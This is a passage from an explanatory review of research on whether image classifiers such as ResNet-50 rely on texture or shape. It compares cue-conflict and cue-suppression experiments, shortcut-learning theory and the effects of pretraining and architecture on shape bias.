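The final network is shape-biased, even though its training included no repainted photographs. Its answer matched the shape more than three times as often as the standard network's did, so its higher shape-bias score does not come only from getting worse at recognizing texture. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4 to 30.5 percent.

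Together, the changes lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points, and nearly all of that loss came from the last three. Colour distortion and blur together raised shape bias by 11 points without lowering accuracy. The effects are additive, as Hermann and colleagues call them, only in the sense that each change added some shape bias. Colour distortion, blur and noise raised it by a total of 23 points when used separately, but by less than 17 when used together.

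In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that were blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour at first, then became clearer during training. The schedule follows measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, one version raised the shape bias from 34 to 70 percent and accuracy from 63.0 to 65.0 percent. Another reached a shape bias of 83 percent but lost about four percentage points of accuracy. Training can therefore increase shape bias without reducing accuracy, at least up to a point.

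When Lu and colleagues tested the changes in blur, contrast and colour separately, contrast had the largest effect. It gave a shape bias of 73 percent by itself, compared with 41 percent for blur and 85 percent for all three together. They explain that strong contrasts in an image mostly mark the structure of objects, and weak ones mostly mark texture. Shape bias was lower when the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour came in random order.

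The way a network is optimised affects its texture bias even when the training images stay the same. In a smaller experiment with 16 categories, Hermann and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Higher rates went with more shape answers and fewer texture answers. They suggest that large steps add randomness to training, much as adding noise to the images does.

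### Shape in the late layers

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" may still encode the cat's shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained a linear classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from a late layer's activations. With 16 categories, chance accuracy was 6.25 percent.

A linear classifier trained on cue-conflict images recovered shape more accurately than texture from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (77.9 against 65.6 percent). It recovered the texture of 80.9 percent of images and the shape of 66.2 percent from ResNet-50's features just before global average pooling. Yet only 15.7 percent of the same ResNet-50's own answers matched the shape. The 66.2 and 15.7 percent figures are not strictly comparable, because ResNet-50 itself was not trained on cue-conflict images, but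 the large gap suggests that much of the shape information reaches the end of the network without affecting its answer.

Shape became harder to recover after pooling. A linear classifier that reads the grid before pooling can weight each of the 49 positions separately, so it can use the fact that an ear was above a paw. Averaging removes this position information, but that harms texture less because texture looks much the same wherever it appears. Part of the loss of shape therefore comes from the design of the network, even in the study that puts most weight on the data.

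### Kayyam's squares and circles

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kayyam attributes the texture bias mainly to this kind of loss. He argues that convolutional filters cover small areas and so favour local patterns over long-range structure, and that pooling then discards the spatial relations that define an overall shape. In his view, training on altered images changes a network's outputs but not this mechanism, and the bias returns when conditions change.

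Kayyam's experiment uses images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one object. In the 5,000 training images, every square has a grating of stripes and every circle has a dotted pattern, so either shape or texture alone is enough to classify all of them correctly. The size and position of the objects vary at random, so neither predicts the class. Kayyam trained four kinds of network from random weights, without altering the images, and repeated each training ten times.

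He then tested them on 2,000 images in four conditions. The first paired shape and pattern as in training, and the second swapped the pairings, giving dotted squares and striped circles. The third filled the whole image with one pattern, with no shape, and the fourth showed the shape without its pattern.

- **CNN.** It was almost perfect on the familiar pairs. On swapped pairs its accuracy, scored by shape, collapsed because its answers followed the texture. It did better with texture alone than with shape alone.
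- **Multilayer perceptron (MLP).** This network has no convolution. Every unit in its first layer receives every pixel, with a separate weight for each. It also solved the familiar pairs and followed texture on the swapped ones.
- **Vision transformer (ViT).** It too followed texture, although its patches can exchange information across the whole image.
- **Sparse CNN.** This is a CNN that suppresses most of its weaker responses. It got substantially more of the swapped and shape-only images right than the ordinary CNN did, with no loss on the familiar pairs. The advantage disappeared when Kayyam repeated the test with textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes.

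With two classes, a network that ignores texture and has learned nothing about shape would score about 50 percent on the swapped pairs by guessing, and one that always follows texture would score zero. Accuracy well below 50 percent is therefore evidence of a preference for texture, and not only of weak shape recognition.

The comparison between texture alone and shape alone is less reliable. The texture-only images are covered edge to edge with the pattern, so they contain more texture than any training image. The shape-only images have an unfamiliar surface and no more shape than the originals. Kayyam notes that removing shape while keeping texture is much harder than the reverse.

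Training was also short, at about 200 weight updates (ten passes through 5,000 images in batches of 256), compared with hundreds of thousands for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The experiment shows which of two cues these networks learn first when either is enough to classify the images. Longer training might change the outcome, but once a network classifies every training image correctly, further training does little to make it learn a second cue.

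### A network without convolution

Of the four, the MLP is the most informative test of Kayyam's argument, and it provides evidence against it. He attributes the texture bias to small filters and pooling, but the MLP has neither and still follows texture, so those features can't be necessary for the bias, at least on these images. Kayyam writes that an MLP has no built-in assumptions about space, so any reliance on texture "must emerge from data alone". If the data can produce the preference in an MLP, they may also produce it in the CNN.

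Convolution could still make a preference stronger. A test would compare how strongly the CNN and the MLP favour texture on images where neither follows it completely. Such images could be made, for instance, by making the patterns fainter until the MLP's answers split evenly. If the CNN still followed texture on those images, that would be good evidence for an effect of convolution.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) also attributes networks' shared preference for certain cues to the cues themselves rather than the architectures. The researchers trained networks on simple coloured figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then separated the cues to see which one each network had learned. A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, and repeating the training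 from ten random starting points changed little. The experiment did not include texture, so it supports the general argument but not the ranking of texture over shape. On ImageNet, Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with an attention mechanism, and the shape bias hardly changed (20.2 against 23.2 percent).

But architecture does matter. When Kayyam made a CNN sparse and changed nothing else, the network made more use of shape. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports a similar effect in object recognition networks. The method keeps only each filter's strongest responses and sets the rest to zero. This raised shape bias even in networks that were already trained, and training them further with the restriction raised it more.

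Another way to change the architecture is to spread out the weights of each filter. A filter three weights wide normally covers three neighbouring positions. With gaps of two positions between them, the same three weights cover seven. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared an ImageNet-trained network with spread-out filters to the ordinary version, retraining only the final layer for each new dataset. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5 to 57.6 percent and on silhouettes from 92.9 to 95.0 percent, but lowered it on photographs of dog breeds from 71.5 to 45.0 percent.

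Sawada and colleagues attribute the worse performance on dogs to shape bias, which they see as a disadvantage on texture-rich images. However, the wider filters did no harm on a dataset made up entirely of textures (46.8 against 46.6 percent), so the network could evidently still use texture in general. Perhaps the gaps in the filters miss the very fine detail that distinguishes breeds.

### When shape and texture both predict the label

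The findings of Hermann and colleagues and of Kayyam can both be true because they answer different questions. In the Navon experiment, the label depended on only one cue, shape or texture, and the networks learned whichever it was. Kayyam's networks could use either cue and used texture, but a preference for texture when both cues are available is weak evidence of how well a network can learn shape.

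The experiments still lack a common explanation for why networks favour one cue over another. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a case in which texture was not the easier cue. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and made two of the three features predict the label perfectly. When those two were shape and texture, a linear classifier recovered shape better than texture from the representations learned by AlexNet and ResNet-50. When they were colour and shape, it recovered colour better.

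Colour was the easiest feature to recover in networks with random weights, followed by shape and then texture, the same order as after training. Training mostly strengthened whichever useful feature was already easier to recover, and sometimes weakened the other one even though it predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen measured what the layers contained, while Kayyam measured answers to conflicting cues. But both experiments made shape and texture equally predictive, and their results favoured opposite cues. The outcome must therefore depend on the particular shapes and patterns, and a general rule that CNNs prefer texture cannot be right.

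### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of shortcut learning based on two quantities. Predictivity is how often a cue indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input. A network may rely on a less predictive cue if that cue is more available.

To vary the two separately, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core cue, which is the one the network ought to use. The predictivity of cue $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

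$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The network doesn't see these numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

in which $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the strength of each cue. A larger $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut stand out more without making it right more often. The researchers compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, because some use of a correlated cue is justified.

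When both cues were right 90 percent of the time, fully connected networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was right only 85 percent of the time but was 64 times as strong, they still relied on it more than the best classifier would. The bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks with only linear layers, so it seems to depend on the nonlinear step between layers, which nearly all modern networks have.

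The researchers also derived the effect mathematically for a very wide network with two layers. With the usual nonlinear step, which replaces negative values with zero, the network's predictions depend more on cue 1 than on cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of the cue, and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong. In a purely linear network, strength creates no such difference by the same measure. The derivation relies on approximations and assumes little variation within each class. It gives the direction of the preference but not its size, so the factor of 1.24 is not an estimate for real images.

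This theory doesn't depend on convolution, which fits the behaviour of Kayyam's MLP. It may also explain why texture did so well on his images. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels, and a circle of the same width covers about 113. When overlaid, the two shapes differ only in the 31 or so pixels at the corners, while stripes and dots differ across the whole surface.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested how an object's area affects a ResNet-18's reliance on it. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network favoured its colour over the square's, even when the circle's colour was the less reliable guide to the label. Networks may rely on backgrounds for the same reason, since the background often fills more of a photograph than the object does.

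Area also affects the original cue-conflict test, in which the texture covers the background as well as the object. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) replaced the background with white, then gradually restored the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture grew in proportion to the amount restored, and it also grew with the size of the object. Doubling an object's width and height doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its area, so enlarging it adds more texture than shape. Part of the texture bias measured in 2019 therefore depends on how much texture the images contained.

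The same terms apply to ImageNet training. Random crops make the outline less predictive, because they often remove part or all of it, and they enlarge the surface that remains. Blur, noise and low contrast make texture less available. But nobody has measured how well shape and texture each predict the labels in ImageNet, and availability depends on the network as well as the image, as BagNet-17 shows. Nobody can therefore say how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the architecture.

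### Whether shape use requires a new architecture

Kayyam's strongest claim is that the bias will not go away without new architectures. Hermann and colleagues and Lu and colleagues got their shape-bias scores from an unmodified ResNet-50, which is evidence against this claim. Kayyam would reply that these scores can mislead. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, he argues that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments of contour instead of an object's overall structure. The cue-conflict test cannot settle this, because a network that recognises a cat's ear scores the same as one that recognises the whole cat.

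Lu and colleagues ran a test that comes closer, using 6,874 pictures of scenes whose parts together form a large, simple shape that no single part reveals. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7 percent of the pictures, and one trained on repainted photographs did so in 14.3 percent. The second figure supports Kayyam, because repainting produces a high shape bias but evidently not much use of overall structure. Changing only the training images, to those that imitate developing eyesight, raised ResNet-50's score to 36.2 percent. This is still low, but it is roughly four times the ordinary model's score.

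The architectures that Kayyam recommends have not yet shown a comparable gain. One of them, the capsule network, is meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together, so it might be expected to favor shape. *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* tested several capsule networks on cue-conflict images and found no consistent advantage for shape.

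## The 2025 experiment that removed one cue at a time

Shape-bias scores come from cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture belong to different objects, which rarely happens in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture but depend mainly on local shape. Three of the four researchers work at the Berlin institute BIFOLD. According to its article *Rethinking how models "see"*, the project began because they wanted to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images, and the cue-conflict test works only for everyday photographs.

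### Three objections to the cue-conflict images

Style transfer in the 2019 images carried over colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable bits of chair. A network that answers "chair" may be using those bits. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a large group of ImageNet-trained networks. The networks tended to recognise transferred texture best in categories they also recognised well from silhouettes and line drawings. This correlation is only suggestive, because some categories may be easier to recognise in every form.

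The texture also covered the background. In an image that combines the shape of an airplane with the texture of clocks, clocks fill the sky as well as the plane, so the sky adds evidence for "clock" and none for "airplane". Kayyam, who defends the texture-bias claim, accepts this criticism. But networks also favoured texture in the 2019 control with filled silhouettes and in his own experiment, where the texture covered only the object. The background can therefore explain part of why the preference was so strong, but not why networks preferred texture to shape.

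The third objection is that people answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have led anyone who was unsure to match outlines. Burgert and colleagues instead used written category names in alphabetical order. The icons may have inflated the human preference for shape, but they can't have affected the networks, which never saw them.

### Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour

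To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 3×3 grid scrambles how an object's parts fit together, but each piece is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a cat's head. The researchers call this suppressing global shape. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up many of the parts, which they call suppressing local shape.

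To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If $I_p$ is the colour at position $p$, the new colour is

$$\hat I_p = \frac{\sum_q w_{pq}\, I_q}{\sum_q w_{pq}}, \qquad w_{pq} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|I_p-I_q\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

The first factor gives less weight to distant neighbours, and the second gives less weight to neighbours of a different colour. The researchers used a window 12 pixels wide with $\sigma_s = 75$ and $\sigma_c = 170$. In a window this small, the first factor stays above 0.99, so the weights depend almost entirely on colour. Hairs of similar colour blend together, while a sharp boundary between a dark cat and a white wall stays visible. The researchers removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

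The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs to check that the shape and texture treatments each mostly affected the intended cue. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and by the amount of fine detail, and shape by comparing the edges in the altered and original images. A score of 1 means no measured loss.

| Treatment | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
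| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 6×6 shuffling | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Of the smoothing methods, the bilateral filter had the best balance between removing texture and preserving edges, but it left about half of the measured texture. The other methods in the table removed more texture but damaged edges more.

The scores for shuffling are harder to interpret. The researchers capped the texture score at 1, so it cannot reflect any fine detail that the new cuts add. The shape score compares edges at the same position in both images, so a cat's ear that moves intact to another corner counts as lost. The shape score of 0.18 therefore shows that the edges moved, but not how much local shape the shuffling destroyed.

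### What people and networks could still recognise

The main experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, either unaltered or with one cue suppressed, so that nobody could recognise an altered photograph from having seen another version earlier. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. Participants could also answer "not clear".

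The networks classified the same images. For each category, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in it, and they counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. On unaltered photographs, people and the networks in the table were between 86 and 97 percent accurate. The table shows what share of that accuracy they kept when a cue was removed.

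| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
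| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture and almost three quarters when they shuffled the photographs on the 6×6 grid. This is the main evidence for their conclusion that the network depends more on local shape than on texture.

Training can reduce this weakness without a change in architecture. The third row shows another ResNet-50, trained for 600 passes through ImageNet instead of 100 and on more heavily altered images. It kept 62 percent of its accuracy without local shape. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, did slightly better. But modern training doesn't always help. EfficientNet also had long, elaborate training but kept only 24 percent.

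The ViT was about as robust as the modern ResNet-50. CLIP, a transformer that learned to match 400 million images with their captions, came within about three percentage points of people's accuracy loss on every treatment, but this doesn't mean that it recognises objects in the same way.

The requirement of a total above 0.5 lowered the networks' scores. When the researchers counted the highest-scoring category as the answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36 percent without local shape instead of 28, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75 percent instead of 65, almost the human figure. This comparison seems fairer because people could give their best guess without being sure. The standard ResNet-50 still trailed people by about 40 points.

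This ResNet-50 also differed from the one in the 2019 experiment. Burgert and colleagues trained it on random crops covering at least 30 percent of each photograph, rather than the usual 8 percent. Larger crops raise shape bias, so their network may favour texture less than the usual ResNet-50 does.

### What the 28 percent shows

Shuffling the pieces of the 6×6 grid could also lower the accuracy of a BagNet, Brendel and Bethge's network that ignores how patches fit together, so the ResNet-50's results on the shuffled photographs don't show that it works differently from a BagNet. The largest BagNet uses 33-pixel patches, which are slightly smaller than the 37-pixel pieces, but it takes them from all over the image, regardless of where the cuts are. A patch fits inside a piece at only 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical ones, or about 2 percent of the combinations. Nearly all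 the other patches mix fragments from unrelated parts of the photograph.

Smaller patches are more likely to escape the cuts, with about 32 percent of 17-pixel patches and 61 percent of 9-pixel patches remaining whole. The large drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that ResNet-50 does not rely only on very fine texture, but it is much weaker evidence against reliance on unordered fragments 30 pixels wide. Testing BagNets on the same shuffled photographs would show how much accuracy a network that relies on such fragments loses.

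Some of the drop also comes from the cuts themselves, which add straight edges that real objects don't have. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues copied only the two-pixel seams from a shuffled photograph onto the intact original. The table gives the accuracy each network kept with the seams alone and with full shuffling. The researchers ran this control on 4×4 and 8×8 grids, but not on the 6×6 grid of the main experiment.

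| Network | 4×4, seams only | 4×4, shuffled | 8×8, seams only | 8×8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The seams of an 8×8 grid cover about 12 percent of the image and leave every part of the object in place, but they reduce the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 46 percent. The seams of a 4×4 grid reduce it by 19 percent, so the loss from seams alone on a 6×6 grid would probably lie between the two. That would be a substantial part of the 72 percent loss in the main experiment. The seams also interrupt the object's real contours, so the loss they cause is not purely an artefact.

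The control also makes it unlikely that familiarity with seams is the main reason for the modern ResNet-50's advantage. One alteration used in its training pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, which produces straight seams. The researchers acknowledge that such similarities between training and test alterations may have affected their results. But on the 8×8 grid, the two ResNet-50s coped about equally well with seams alone, and the modern one did much better on shuffled images.

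The best evidence that shuffling preserves useful texture comes from a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. Their patterns repeat within a small area, so a 37-pixel piece can still contain enough to identify them. For most other classes, the ResNet-50 evidently needs larger intact areas. The 83 percent it kept on the 3×3 grid suggests that areas about 75 pixels wide are often enough. Contours are probably important there, but these areas also contain coarse patterns and show how small parts are arranged.

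### How much texture the filter leaves behind

Kayyam objects that the treatments don't remove either cue completely, so the networks can still use what remains. Burgert and colleagues list the same limitation. Shape, texture and colour depend on one another, so no filter can separate them perfectly.

The ResNet-50 may depend on both local shape and texture more than the test suggests, because the experiment removed neither cue completely. A 37-pixel piece still contains bits of contour, so the model might have lost even more accuracy with no local shape at all. The filter left about half of the measured texture. The model kept 80 percent of its accuracy under that filter, and nobody knows how much it would keep with no texture.

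The two losses are hard to compare because the shape treatment was much harsher. On the researchers' own scales, shuffling reduced shape to 0.18, while the filter reduced texture to 0.52. Several further tests support their ranking, although none makes the two treatments equally strong. Results on photographs were broadly similar when they used Gaussian blur, which removes more texture, and when they rotated the squares instead of shuffling them. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape preserved, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

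The choice of photographs may also have made texture seem less important. The researchers mostly picked the validation images that a pretrained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, adding others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. A network that is very confident about a photograph can often lose some evidence and still classify it correctly. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, models kept on average only 62 percent of their accuracy after a treatment that removed half the texture, compared with 80 percent in the main experiment. Without local shape, they kept 24 percent. The choice of photographs may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because distinguishing 1,000 classes is also harder than distinguishing 16.

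Local shape mattered more than texture in 88 percent of the classes, so the ranking does not depend on a few unusual categories. Reliance on texture was unusually high in classes such as Chesapeake Bay retrievers, stingrays, bath towels and alligators.

The human participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a short list of categories. They might have recognised more of the shuffled objects with more time, so the 76 percent measures only quick recognition.

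### How texture can win a conflict without being necessary

Suppose a simple classifier gives three points to the class indicated by texture and two to the class indicated by shape, then chooses the class with the most points.

| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without texture | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without shape | 3 | 0 | Cat |
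| Cat with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

A suppression test would show no reliance on texture, because the classifier is still right when texture is missing. A cue-conflict test would give it a shape bias of zero. Both results are correct, because the classifier can use either cue alone but follows texture when the two conflict.

People's preference for a cue also differs from their reliance on it, but with the cues reversed. They chose shape in about 96 percent of the 2019 conflicts in which they named either cue, but lost less than 4 percent of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues scrambled global shape. People can usually recognise an animal from its head alone, and a 3×3 grid often leaves the head intact, so the small loss doesn't show that they make little use of shape.

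The July 2026 paper *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* also distinguishes preference from reliance. Kayyam similarly distinguishes sensitivity to shape from the dominance of shape, and sees no contradiction between the two kinds of test.

Kim and colleagues used a different method and similarly concluded that the ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture. They showed networks either white outlines on a black background or rearranged patches from inside an object, and recorded how high the correct class ranked among all 1,000. The outlines and patches came from different categories, each chosen because people could recognise it by the cue shown. Texture accounted for 0.49 of the ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But their score measures sensitivity to each cue, so it does not show that the network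 would classify by shape when the two cues conflict.

They also criticise the suppression test because it did not show the expected shift towards shape in networks trained with methods meant to encourage the use of shape. This is a problem for using suppression to measure preference, but less of a problem for Burgert and colleagues, who set out to measure reliance. A network that learns to use shape more may well lose more accuracy when shape is scrambled.

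Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The 2019 claim was about texture versus global shape, and the new results hardly contradict it on that comparison. The standard ResNet-50 lost 20.5 percent of its accuracy when the researchers weakened texture and 16.8 percent when they scrambled global shape. The strong evidence for shape is about local shape, some of which the 2019 study counted as texture, such as the contours in its wall of bottles. Kayyam argues in *Position* that apparent shape bias usually comes from local fragments, which is close to saying that CNNs depend on local shape.

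The new results rule out a common reading of the 2019 experiment, that a ResNet-50 recognises ordinary objects by texture and hardly uses shape. They do not show that the model no longer follows texture when texture and shape indicate different objects. This matters for shortcuts because a misleading cue can cause errors even when a model does not need it. A classifier that uses both the lungs and a hospital's mark on an X-ray might work well without the mark but still misdiagnose a healthy patient whose X-ray has it.

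## How pretraining method and architecture change the use of shape and texture

The networks in the 2019 experiment all learned from human labels. Developers can now also start from backbones pretrained on unlabeled images (self-supervised pretraining) or on images with captions. Many are vision transformers (ViTs) instead of CNNs. These backbones often use shape more than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, but the cause is hard to identify because they usually differ from it in several ways.

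### Training ResNet-50 without labels

If ImageNet's labels cause the texture bias, networks that learn without labels should have less of it. In an early comparison, Hermann and colleagues (2020) tested four self-supervised methods. In rotation prediction, the network predicts whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the exemplar method, it learns to give altered copies of one photograph similar features. SimCLR also matches altered copies, using random crops, colour distortion and blur. BigBiGAN learns to generate images from codes and to convert real images into codes of the same kind.

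None of these methods trains a network to classify objects, so the researchers froze the filters and trained a new final layer on ImageNet's labels before testing the network on the cue-conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Named shape | Named texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |
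| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% | 55.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Supervised, with SimCLR's alterations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% |

SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the self-supervised methods, 15 points above ordinary supervised training. But a supervised network trained on the same altered images scored even higher. This suggests that the alterations matter more than the absence of labels.

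The rotation network scored higher mainly because its answers matched the texture less often. They matched the texture on 18 percentage points fewer of the images than the supervised network's answers did, and the shape on only 0.7 points more. Hermann and colleagues suggest that many textures are useless for predicting rotation because they look the same whichever way up they are. The rotation network was also much worse than the supervised network at recognising ordinary photographs.

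The rotation network's advantage also depends on how the researchers obtained the answers. In another test, they trained no new layer and gave each cue-conflict image the label of the images with the most similar features. The rotation network then matched the shape on 3.3 percent of images and the texture on 42.7 percent, compared with 4.3 and 60.5 percent for the supervised network. For both networks, about 7 percent of these matches were to shape.

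Architecture had a modest effect in the same study. The researchers trained both AlexNet and ResNet-50 with supervised learning, rotation prediction and the exemplar method. AlexNet scored higher with all three methods, and rotation prediction gave the highest score on both networks. Replacing convolution with attention made little difference, but each position could attend only to a neighbourhood 7 positions wide. The result is therefore weak evidence about ViTs, which have no such limit. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 percent, so the resemblance did not give them a human preference for shape.

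### Scoring shape and texture separately

The rotation network is a real example of the problem with ratios that Kim and colleagues describe, in which shape bias rises because a network has become worse at recognising texture. The researchers found another example when they gradually reduced the precision of ResNet weights from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

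They also object to limiting the answers to a few categories. If a network scores "rabbit" highest for a picture, followed by "cat" and then "dog", a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" records its answer as "cat". Going from all 1,000 classes to the restricted list raises the standard ResNet-50's shape bias from 19 to 22 percent, but lowers that of one network with strong adversarial training from 90 to 74 percent.

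Kim and colleagues' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, uses the outlines and rearranged patches described in the previous section. It scores each cue by how high the correct class ranks among all the classes. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$, and there are $N$ outline images, then

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. If the correct class ranks 1st, 2nd, 4th and 100th for four outlines, the shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44, whereas accuracy is 25 percent. If the correct class ranks 1st, 1st, 2nd and 5th for four textures, the texture sensitivity is 0.675. Shape's share of the total is then 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.675), or 39 percent. Kim and colleagues call this share the shape preference, although no test image contains conflicting shape and texture cues.

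### What 32 versions of ResNet-50 recognise

The researchers applied both tests to 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The table shows the published scores averaged within each group. The shape share is calculated from the two average sensitivities, and the last column gives the usual shape bias, measured with restricted answers.

| Training | Networks | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape share | Cue-conflict shape bias |
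|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| Mixing or masking images | 8 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 55% | 20% |
| Distorting texture | 5 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 56% | 32% |
| Repainting or conflicting cues | 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 57% | 30% |
| Matching altered copies, without labels | 3 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 57% | 24% |
| Adversarial training | 12 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 50% | 52% |

Mixing images made networks much better at recognising both shape and texture, but the cue-conflict score doesn't reflect this improvement and falls slightly. The self-supervised networks have the same shape share as those trained on repainted or conflicting images, but more of their change came from recognising textures less well. Their texture sensitivity fell by 0.10, while their shape sensitivity rose by 0.06.

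The two tests disagree most about adversarial training. In the cue-conflict test, it increases the use of shape more than any other method in the table, but in REFINED-BIAS it has no significant effect on the balance between shape and texture. The network given the strongest version of one type of adversarial training has a cue-conflict shape bias of 74 percent, but its shape sensitivity is 0.43, below the standard network's 0.56. It follows shape more often when the cues conflict but recognises plain outlines less well. Both findings can be correct, but the 74 percent is not evidence of better shape recognition.

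It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from mixing images. Kim and colleagues describe each network as the standard one with a single strategy added, but their list of settings shows other differences. Seven of the eight networks in this group trained for 300 to 800 passes through ImageNet, and the group used several optimisers and loss functions. Longer training or a different loss could account for part of the gain.

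### The choice of classes and the expected answers

REFINED-BIAS covers 20 categories. Kim and colleagues chose ten for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten for their distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. People named 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures, compared with 78 and 42 percent on the older cue-conflict images.

But the two scores come from different objects, so a network could score well on shape because it knows hourglasses and badly on texture because it doesn't know coral. The test also leaves out most of the classes in which shape and texture are both useful, like cats, where the question of preference is most interesting. When the researchers repeated the comparison with less distinctive categories, none of the four methods they expected to favour shape had a significant effect, but adversarial training did.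 They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories, but it may equally mean that their results hold only for such categories.

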